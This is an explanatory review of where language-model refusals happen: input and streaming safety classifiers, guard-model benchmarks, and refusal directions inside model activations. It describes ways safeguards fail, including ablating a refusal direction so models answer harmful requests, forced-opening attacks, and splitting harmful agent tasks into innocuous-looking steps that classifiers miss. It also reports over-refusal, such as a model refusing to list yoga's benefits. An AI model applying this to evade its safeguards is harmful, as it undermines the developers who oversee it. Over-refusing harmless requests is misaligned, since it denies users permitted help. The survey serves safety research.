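# Where in a generation a language model decides to refuse: before it answers, inside the network, in its first words, or partway through

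## At which points between a request and an answer can a refusal happen?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies turn such models into assistants by training them further on conversations, and part of that training teaches them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, usually in words like "I cannot help with that". Many companies also run separate safety software around the model, which can reject requests too. The same apology on a user's screen may therefore come from the model or from this software, and the decision to refuse may happen at different moments.

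A refusal that comes before the model has processed the request uses little compute, but it can be based only on the request itself. A refusal halfway through an answer is based on more evidence, but the user may already have read the first half. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained or configured it to refuse. An attempted jailbreak that gets past one point of refusal can still fail at a later one. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which the system refuses a harmless request.

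### The path of a request

One user might ask how to buy things with stolen credit cards, while another asks how to dispute charges a thief made on her card. Both requests are about stolen cards, so a system that reacted to single words would treat them alike.

Each message first reaches the provider's servers, where an input classifier may score it and block it if the score is too high. This classifier is a separate model that judges the request before the main model's answer goes out. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that a request declined by the company's safety classifiers at this stage returns empty content and a count of zero output tokens. The guide also warns that harmless work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can trigger the classifiers, so the second user's request may be blocked.

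Software then cuts the text into tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. Anthropic puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters. A chat template, a fixed format that comes with each model, joins the messages into one sequence and adds special tokens to mark who is speaking. Many templates end with an assistant header, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

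The model then passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Gemma-3-27B, the open Google model that Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) studied in *What the model knows but does not say*, has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers in each vector. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the request is the first place where the model can have taken in the whole request. The closing tokens of the template come just after. By the end of these tokens, the activations may already lean towards refusing, which researchers describe with a "refusal direction" in the space of activations. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that chat models refused harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction.

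The KV cache stores part of this computation, namely the keys and values that the model's attention layers use to look back at earlier tokens. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that the model can reuse them because later tokens never change the representation of an earlier one. Whatever the model computed about the credit card request while reading it therefore stays the same, and any later switch between complying and refusing has to come from the activations of new tokens.

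The model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each piece as soon as it exists. The first few words often show whether the model is refusing, as with "I can't" to the first user and "Call your bank" to the second. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

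Reasoning models write a chain of thought before those first words, and it may include reasoning about whether to help at all. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue that a model without a chain of thought has to decide at the border between request and answer. They add that a model with one can decide as the reasoning starts, anywhere within it, or in the passage from reasoning to answer. The claim about models without a chain of thought is slightly too strict, because a model that has begun to comply can in principle still break off and refuse.

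A second piece of software outside the model, a streaming classifier, may check the answer repeatedly while the model writes it and can stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic, called an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens together with the request. If it stops the answer partway through, the user is left with only part of it.

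| Refusal point | Who acts | What the refusal can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the request | Provider's system | The request |
| Internal state at the end of the request | Model | The request, as activations |
| Chain of thought | Model | The request and the reasoning so far |
| First words of the answer | Model | The request and any finished reasoning |
| Change of course partway through | Model | All of that, plus the answer so far |
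| Outside monitor on the stream | Provider's system | The answer so far, often with the request |

Developers can sometimes tell whether a classifier or the model itself refused. *Handle streaming refusals* describes how Anthropic's interface labels a classifier's refusal as such and returns the model's own refusal as ordinary text. The two are less separate inside the system. Cunningham and colleagues also feed the model's own activations to a small classifier, so the provider's software refuses based on a signal from the model.

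### Three meanings of "decide"

An outside classifier's decision is easy to find because it happens when a score crosses a threshold. Saying that the model itself "decided to refuse" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a model "decided to refuse" can mean three things. The first is that the model recognised harm, so its activations separate the fraudster's request from the victim's. The second is that the outcome was settled, meaning that the model would refuse in almost every continuation from that point. The earliest such point is the decision point. The third is that the model wrote the refusal, producing tokens such as "I can't". The location also has two parts, the position in the text and the depth in the layers, and studies often report only one of them.

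A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B 20 harmful medical requests, of which it refused 14 and answered 6. They used one tool to translate the activations at each token into a short description, and another model to label each description as neutral, concerned or refusing. While Gemma was reading, concern appeared in 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, all six it later answered, and none of 20 harmless controls. Refusal appeared in 5 of the 14 refused requests during reading and in all 14 during writing. It never appeared in the six that Gemma answered.

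The researchers infer that the model commits to refusing as it writes, but their data don't quite support this. They had the model pick the most probable token at every step, so each request had only one possible answer and the outcome was fixed before the first word. Only a readable sign of refusing appeared late. The sample is also small, and the translating tool may add its own knowledge to its descriptions, as they acknowledge.

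A model can also recognize harm only after it has started answering. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful jailbreaks of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In some of these attacks, the request looked harmless in the model's activations, but signs of harm appeared there once the model was writing the harmful answer, and it kept writing.

A model can also recognise harm and produce a refusal in different layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests appeared around the middle layers. The shift in activations that accompanied a refusal grew towards the last layers. The two were nearly perpendicular (their cosine never exceeded 0.10, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

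### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have three main ways of locating a refusal, and they do not answer the same question.

One way is to read the activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. It usually computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* of the numbers in an activation vector *h* and outputs "harmful" when the sum is above zero. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it.

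A probe can classify every ordinary request correctly without reading the part of the activation that causes refusal. Suppose the activation at the end of a request holds two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*, which are both 1 on ordinary harmful requests and both 0 on harmless ones. The later layers don't use *h₁*, and they produce a refusal whenever *h₂* is above one half. A probe that reads only *h₁* is then right every time. If we set *h₁* to 0 on a harmful request, the probe classifies the request as harmless, but the model still refuses. If we instead leave *h₁* at 1 and set *h₂* to 0, the model complies while the probe still classifies the request as harmful. A jailbreak that lowered only *h₂* below one half would have the same effect, and the probe's accuracy on ordinary requests would not have revealed that this could happen.

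A probe can read information from a network's activations that has little effect on the network's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer factual statements deceptively with "true" or "false". They broke the activations down into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, or later layers may never use what the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse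 in image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's count, though probes could read little of the count from them.

In a small case from Kompella and Mahajan, one direction cleanly separated refusals from compliance at the position where Sarvam-30B gives its verdict, but pushing activations along it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Pushing activations along the harm direction in a middle layer at every generation step turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals and affected only 4% of harmless requests.

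That push provides the second kind of evidence, which comes from changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Researchers either add a multiple of some direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h + αv*, or remove the part of *h* that lies along *v*. If refusals appear or vanish, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe alone cannot establish. The model may not rely on that direction in ordinary use, however. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced refusals by pushing along either of two distinct directions, only one of which also changed whether the model classified the request as harmful. Interventions can also impair other abilities. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models, all four complied with more harmful requests, but they typically also lost 5 to 30% of their scores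 on harmless reasoning tests.

The third method tests the model without changing the network. Researchers cut a finished text at successive points, have the model write the rest several times from each cut, and count the refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this after each sentence of the chain of thought, with ten new continuations per cut. They illustrate the reasoning behind the method with an invented prompt that has two possible chains of thought, one always leading to refusal (a compliance score of 0) and the other always to full compliance (a score of 1). The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 given only the prompt and 0 given either chain, so the chain determines the outcome. They note that consistent outcomes don't prove the decision came before the reasoning, because a model that refuses every time might still decide during the reasoning and reach the same decision each time.

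Sampling several continuations from the same point in a generation gives the most direct evidence of when an outcome is settled, but it doesn't show which part of the network settled it. Its precision also depends on the number of continuations. A model that would refuse three times in four from a given point will still refuse in all ten of ten continuations about 6% of the time.

### The measures

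Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Many studies instead count requests, and score a request as a success if any of several tries works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% with 90 tries.

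The choice of judge affects measured success rates even more. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for missing refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a stricter judge assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes had only translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. When a system has an outside monitor, an attack should count as successful only if the monitor missed it and the answer was harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses both conditions.

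A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and the over-refusal rate is the share that end in a refusal, whichever point caused it. Providers rarely know which of their users' requests are harmless, so they often report how much ordinary traffic a classifier flags. Anthropic's first system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for its successor. These figures include any correct flags. They are also of little use for judging how a classifier handles borderline requests like the card victim's, which make up a small part of traffic and probably a large part of the errors.

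Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes network delay, queueing, reading the whole request and writing one token. The research group Epoch AI measured it with reasoning switched off and estimated about 1.3 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on a 50,000-token request and about 17 seconds on an 850,000-token request. A classifier that has to finish before the model starts adds its running time to that wait.

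## How well can a classifier judge a request before the model answers?

An input classifier is usually a language model, called a guard model, and is often much smaller than the model it protects. To build one, a developer writes a policy, collects examples of requests that do and don't break it, trains a language model on them, and picks a score above which the system refuses.

### From a written policy to a score

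*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which Meta released in December 2023, set a pattern that many open guard models still follow. The classifier's input contains a policy with six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and self-harm, along with the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. For training data, the researchers took opening requests from conversations that Anthropic had released and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's red team, which tests models by attacking them, then labelled each request and answer separately. This gave 13,997 request-answer pairs, and slightly under half of the requests were harmful.

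The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the policy and changed the text's label to "safe". This taught the classifier to apply whatever policy it was given, so other developers could substitute their own.

Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and the probability of that word is the score. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for a newer classifier, which answers a yes-or-no question such as whether a text promotes violence. The score is *s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)), a number between 0 and 1, where *y* and *n* are the network's raw outputs for "yes" and "no". If *y* exceeds *n* by 2, the request scores 0.88, so the classifier would flag it at the paper's threshold of 0.5 but not at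 0.9.

### Benchmark scores and the policies behind them

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed in October 2025. The Qwen Team trained it on over 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as in Meta's dataset (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Language models wrote many of the examples, and the team filled in missing labels using votes from several Qwen models. To keep the classifier from reacting to single words, the team generated pairs of similar requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake.

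Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. To assign this label, the team split the data in two and trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on each half. They marked an example as controversial when the two classifiers trained on the other half disagreed about it. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial requests as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

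Researchers usually summarise a classifier's accuracy with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged requests that are harmful and recall *R* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The Qwen Team report that the largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English benchmarks, while Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, averages 75.9.

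| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 73.5 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 70.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 73.0 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 75.9 |

The figure of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. This is partly fair, since an operator can also choose a mode, but the operator would choose it to fit a policy rather than by benchmark score, and the competing classifiers had only one setting. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, but still about ten points above Llama Guard 4.

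The gap between the modes also shows how much the benchmarks differ. Switching from strict to loose mode lowers the classifier's score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by 14 on ToxicChat, so it can't do well on both with a single setting. When the same classifier judges answers, the switch changes its score by 6 points on one of seven benchmarks and by less than 2 on each of the others. The Qwen Team likewise conclude that benchmarks differ more in how they label requests than in how they label answers.

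They hypothesize that this happens because a borderline request may still receive a safe answer, so whoever labels the request has to predict how the model will respond. A question about overdose thresholds, for example, could come from a nurse, and a model could answer it in a way that helps only a nurse. Some benchmark authors call such a request safe because they trust the model to handle it, while others call it harmful because blocking it is the surest way to avoid a bad answer. Someone who labels the answer itself doesn't have to make this prediction.

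Some evidence suggests that harmful requests often get safe answers. For *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built a training set of 478,532 answers for a classifier that judges answers. Of these, 264,059 responded to harmful requests, and some came from models with reduced safety training. Only 144,721 answers in the whole set were unsafe, so at least 45% of the answers to harmful requests were safe. The annotation form in *WildGuard* (2024) can record such cases because it has separate questions for whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the answer is harmful.

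People disagree about how to label requests, so it is hard to tell a classifier's mistakes from a benchmark's. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked samples from several benchmarks against a single policy and reversed some of the labels. It adds that a reversed label doesn't mean the original was wrong, because the benchmark's creators may have assumed a different policy.

In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of an input classifier reviewed 1,420 of its errors on English benchmarks against their own policy and judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases. They considered 77% of the harmful requests it had supposedly missed to be mislabelled, including a request for a joke about men. Correcting these labels cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Developers who grade their own classifier against their own policy are likely to be generous, so the true miss rate may be higher than 3.1%.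 However, they accepted 97% of the reviewed false alarms as real errors.

### The classifiers of 2026

HaloGuard 1.0 is probably the strongest open successor to Qwen3Guard as a pure input classifier. Its 0.8-billion-parameter version averages 90.9 on the same seven benchmarks, and its 4-billion-parameter version averages 92.1. Neither offers a choice of modes. The developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories and had language models write requests for each one. They also generated harmless versions of harmful requests, keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the intent. The method follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights aren't public.

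Its main weakness is that it wrongly flags many safe requests in some languages. In the developers' own multilingual test, the smaller version flagged 68.5% of the safe requests in Indian languages and 62.7% of those in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version, with five times as many parameters, did only a little better. The developers attribute the errors to limited training data in these languages, which is consistent with the small gain from a larger model.

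Other groups have changed what the classifier is trained on or what it reads. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trained one classifier for both requests and unfinished answers. It averaged 88.2 on requests, against 86.7 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Qwen3Guard's loose mode still did better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch of policies. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a classifier that reads all the internal layers of a language model, where most guard models use only the last. The researchers report that it beat the leading open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

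Another way to handle the disagreement over policies is to let operators write the policy when they use the classifier. Shieldstral takes the policy as a plain question. Calvi and colleagues tested it on harm categories they had designed separately from the training categories, and it scored an F1 of 91.3 with 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with 20 billion, scored 94.1, but it runs much more slowly because it writes a long chain of reasoning before each verdict. Operators still have to decide which borderline requests to refuse, but an adaptable classifier lets them do so without training a new model.

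### What happens when harmful requests are rare

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does, which makes classifiers look better than they would be in use. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 950 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals are wrong.

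More generally, if a share *q* of requests is harmful and the classifier flags a share *t* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of its refusals that are correct is *qt* / (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*). When *q* is this small, *f* matters far more than *t*. Catching every harmful request in the example would add 50 correct refusals, while halving *f* would remove about 500 wrong ones.

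F1 scores hide this problem. The classifier in the example would score about 97 on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, but the same classifier would score 64 on the million requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reject F1 for this reason in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and report the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches while its false-positive rate stays below a fixed limit.

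An operator can raise the threshold to flag fewer requests of both kinds, or lower it to flag more of both. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other two rows use made-up rates for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests flagged | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
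| Low | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 150 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 900 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is at least six times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 40 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones, so letting a harmful request through would have to be about 225 times as bad. An operator might accept that trade-off for requests about biological weapons but not for rude jokes. *HaloGuard 1.0* accordingly sets a separate threshold for each label, with more sensitive settings for high-risk categories.

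Published error rates for open classifiers look bad by this arithmetic. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless benchmark requests and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. At those rates, in a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, it would flag 905 harmful requests and about 43,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it flagged would be harmless. Real traffic is probably much easier to classify, because benchmark authors often include harmless requests that look dangerous. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged only 0.05% of traffic, which shows that a classifier can wrongly flag far fewer requests, at least when it covers a narrow range of harms.

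### What a classifier can and cannot know before the answer

If the system blocks a request before the main model starts, the main model generates no harmful text. The classifier can also use the whole request. Kavumba and colleagues point out that a classifier that checks an answer while it is being generated has to judge unfinished text.

A classifier that reads only the user's request is also immune to one kind of attack. In a forced opening, an attacker puts compliant words at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from them. The request stays the same, so the classifier's output can't change.

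Llama Guard is itself a language model, and Inan and colleagues warn that instructions in the text it classifies might change its verdict. Long requests are also a problem. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, and a system that cuts off longer ones leaves part of the request unchecked. Its developers suggest splitting long inputs into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe, which requires running the classifier several times.

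A bigger limitation is that harm may appear only in the answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user makes a safe request, asking how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. Lenin and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a harmless question about pesticide toxicity leads to an answer that begins to describe a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

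Harm can also build up over several turns. A user might, for instance, split a forbidden procedure into questions that are each acceptable. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define such cases by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, and a score that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold.

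By this definition the harm is detectable, so the obvious fix is to give a better classifier the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues offer strong evidence for this approach. They collected 972 conversations with three user turns each; 750 escalated gradually towards harm and 222 were ordinary chats. They measured how often a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the full transcript, the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) reached 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) reached 0.695, so size doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's lead.

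This result may overstate how well the classifiers work, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, and differences in topic or style may have made them easier to tell apart. The classifiers also scored whole transcripts, so, as the researchers note, the result does not show at which turn a classifier would have stepped in. The turn matters because a classifier that recognises a harmful conversation only after the last answer cannot prevent it.

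Classifiers do much worse when every step of a harmful task looks like routine work. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 harmful tasks for software agents (models that run commands and edit files), each split into steps that seem legitimate, such as debugging or maintenance. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 0.9% of the tasks from their first step and 16.2% when it read all the steps together. Even the best classifier, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, went from only 4.1% to 27.0%. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard performed almost equally when given all the steps, and the researchers suspect that the training data is the bottleneck.

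The two studies are compatible if context helps mainly when the conversation eventually becomes openly harmful. A classifier can learn to recognise a series of questions that together cover how to build a weapon, but it has less evidence to use when the complete list of steps still looks like ordinary programming work.

Even a classifier that used all the information in the conversation so far could only predict the next answer, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Lenin and colleagues use test pairs that each consist of one request and two answers, only one of them safe. A classifier that reads only the request must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. At best, it can estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which depends on the model that answers as well as on the request.

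## What inside the model turns it towards refusal as it reads the request?

Once the main model has read a request, its activations contain what it has computed about the request, so they predict its response better than a separate classifier does. Researchers have found two signals in these activations. One tracks how harmful the request is, and the other pushes the model towards refusing. Researchers disagree about how many directions carry these signals and how closely the two are related.

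### Finding a direction and testing it

Most of these studies find a direction by subtracting averages. Researchers run the model on *n* harmful requests *xᵢ* and *m* harmless requests *yⱼ*, record the activation *h* at the same layer and token position each time, and compute

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *h*(*yⱼ*).

Suppose an activation held only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives *r* = (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives the direction as a unit vector, *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8).

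Adding *r* to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7), which is close to the harmful activations. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it: *h′* = *h* − (*r̂·h*)*r̂*. For (6, 7), *r̂·h* is 9.2 and the result is (0.48, −0.36). The same subtraction moves both groups' averages to (0.32, −0.24), and later layers can then tell the groups apart only by differences in other directions. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on this direction.

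Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) ran this test on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models are now old, but most later work starts from this result. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the request. They then kept the one that worked best on a separate small set.

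Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token sharply lowered the refusal rate and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers' conclusion that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal is too strong for some of their own models. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B could still refuse most harmful requests when it had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). On a second set of 159 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 22.6% with that prompt and 79.9% with no system prompt. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

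The basic effect carries over to newer and quite different models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same two interventions to check the directions it extracted from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers, and that the rotated direction still controls refusal there.

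Arditi and colleagues' models refused almost every harmful request and accepted almost every harmless one, so the subtraction can't separate a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at requests that models get wrong. When a model accepts a harmful request, its activations should resemble those for other harmful requests if they track harmfulness, or those for other accepted requests if they track refusal. Similarly, when a model refuses a harmless request, its activations should resemble those for either other harmless requests or other refused ones.

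At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations of these misjudged requests grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of misjudged request grouped by harmfulness in every model.

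Zhao and colleagues point out that the pattern at the later token could also arise if the activations there still track harmfulness but the model has misclassified these requests. To test this, they extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. They then added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". If the model represents a request as harmful, it should now answer "Certainly", a word of agreement, so the two directions should have opposite effects on the answer.

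When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When asked the same question about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Pushing backward along the harmfulness direction or forward along the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction therefore favoured "No" whether or not that was the right answer.

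A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing it. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words of refusal. If so, it could act very close to the output, making "No" or "Sorry" more likely after the model has decided elsewhere whether to refuse.

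Whatever the refusal direction turns out to be, the harmfulness signal can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations fall in the harmful or the harmless cluster. The model computes these activations anyway, so the check adds very little computation. On persuasion attacks that had got past Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It was competitive with Llama Guard 3 on the other kinds of attack, and was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

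The 57-point gap is the most favourable comparison, and it comes from one model and one type of attack. Zhao and colleagues found more generally that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Such training seems to break the link between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition in place.

Latent Guard may still miss types of harm that its examples don't cover. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, and *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about the Olmo models, found no single direction shared by all subcategories. According to the post, high scores on familiar data are often misleading, because a linear direction can pick up wording or sentence structure instead of meaning. Providers that run activation probes in deployed systems face the same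 problem.

### One refusal direction or many?

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules resembled each other more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities.

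But pushing along almost any of these directions made the models refuse. The researchers tested 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal. Every direction made all three models refuse at least 85% of each half, except the direction for incomplete requests, which was weaker in two models. The style of refusal varied by direction. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it express confusion. The researchers describe refusal as having a single control knob and many styles.

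Pushes this strong could hide differences between directions, because any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. Removing directions is more informative. Removing the direction for ordinary safety refusals turned only 12.5% of Qwen-7B's refusals, 14.1% of Llama-3-8B's and 1.8% of Gemma-2-9B's into non-refusals. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types turned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% into non-refusals, respectively.

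These numbers support a large shared component. If 11 types of refusal relied on 11 perpendicular directions of equal strength, removing their average would leave about 91% of each. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.5, each direction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the average, so the average captures much of each one. Joad and colleagues found the same structure when they broke the activations into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few of its thousands of features. A small core of features recurred across the refusal types, while many others were specific to particular styles or topics.

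The weak effect of removing the safety direction seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues. The choice of models can't explain this, since both studies include Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The test requests probably explain it at least in part, because Arditi and colleagues used openly harmful instructions, while Joad and colleagues' combined test covers a much wider range. When they tested each type of request separately, Joad and colleagues report, removing the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30 to 50% of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The 1.8% for Gemma is still hard to explain this way.

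According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues had already found in 2025 that refusal depends on "cones" of directions rather than a single one, and that any direction in a cone can produce or suppress it. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' results, which showed that one direction can control refusal but didn't rule out others.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of harm. Joad and colleagues found the widest gaps between safety refusals and refusals of other kinds, so both findings can be true.

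Removing a direction may also change how the model refuses without making it comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about its own hidden instructions. The study removed 250 features associated with the second type of refusal and tested the model on 20 questions about its hidden instructions. A language model that judged the answers found that formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections, where the model changes the subject or answers vaguely, rose from 35% to 50%. The remaining 10% were neither. A classifier that looks for typical phrases put the refusal rate at 100% before the removal and 35% after, which could be mistaken for a large loss of safety.

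For harmful requests, by contrast, the same judge labelled 70% of the answers after the matching removal as refusals, 5% as deflections and 25% as neither. Deflection is therefore a common result of removal but not the only one, and studies that count refusal phrases can't detect it.

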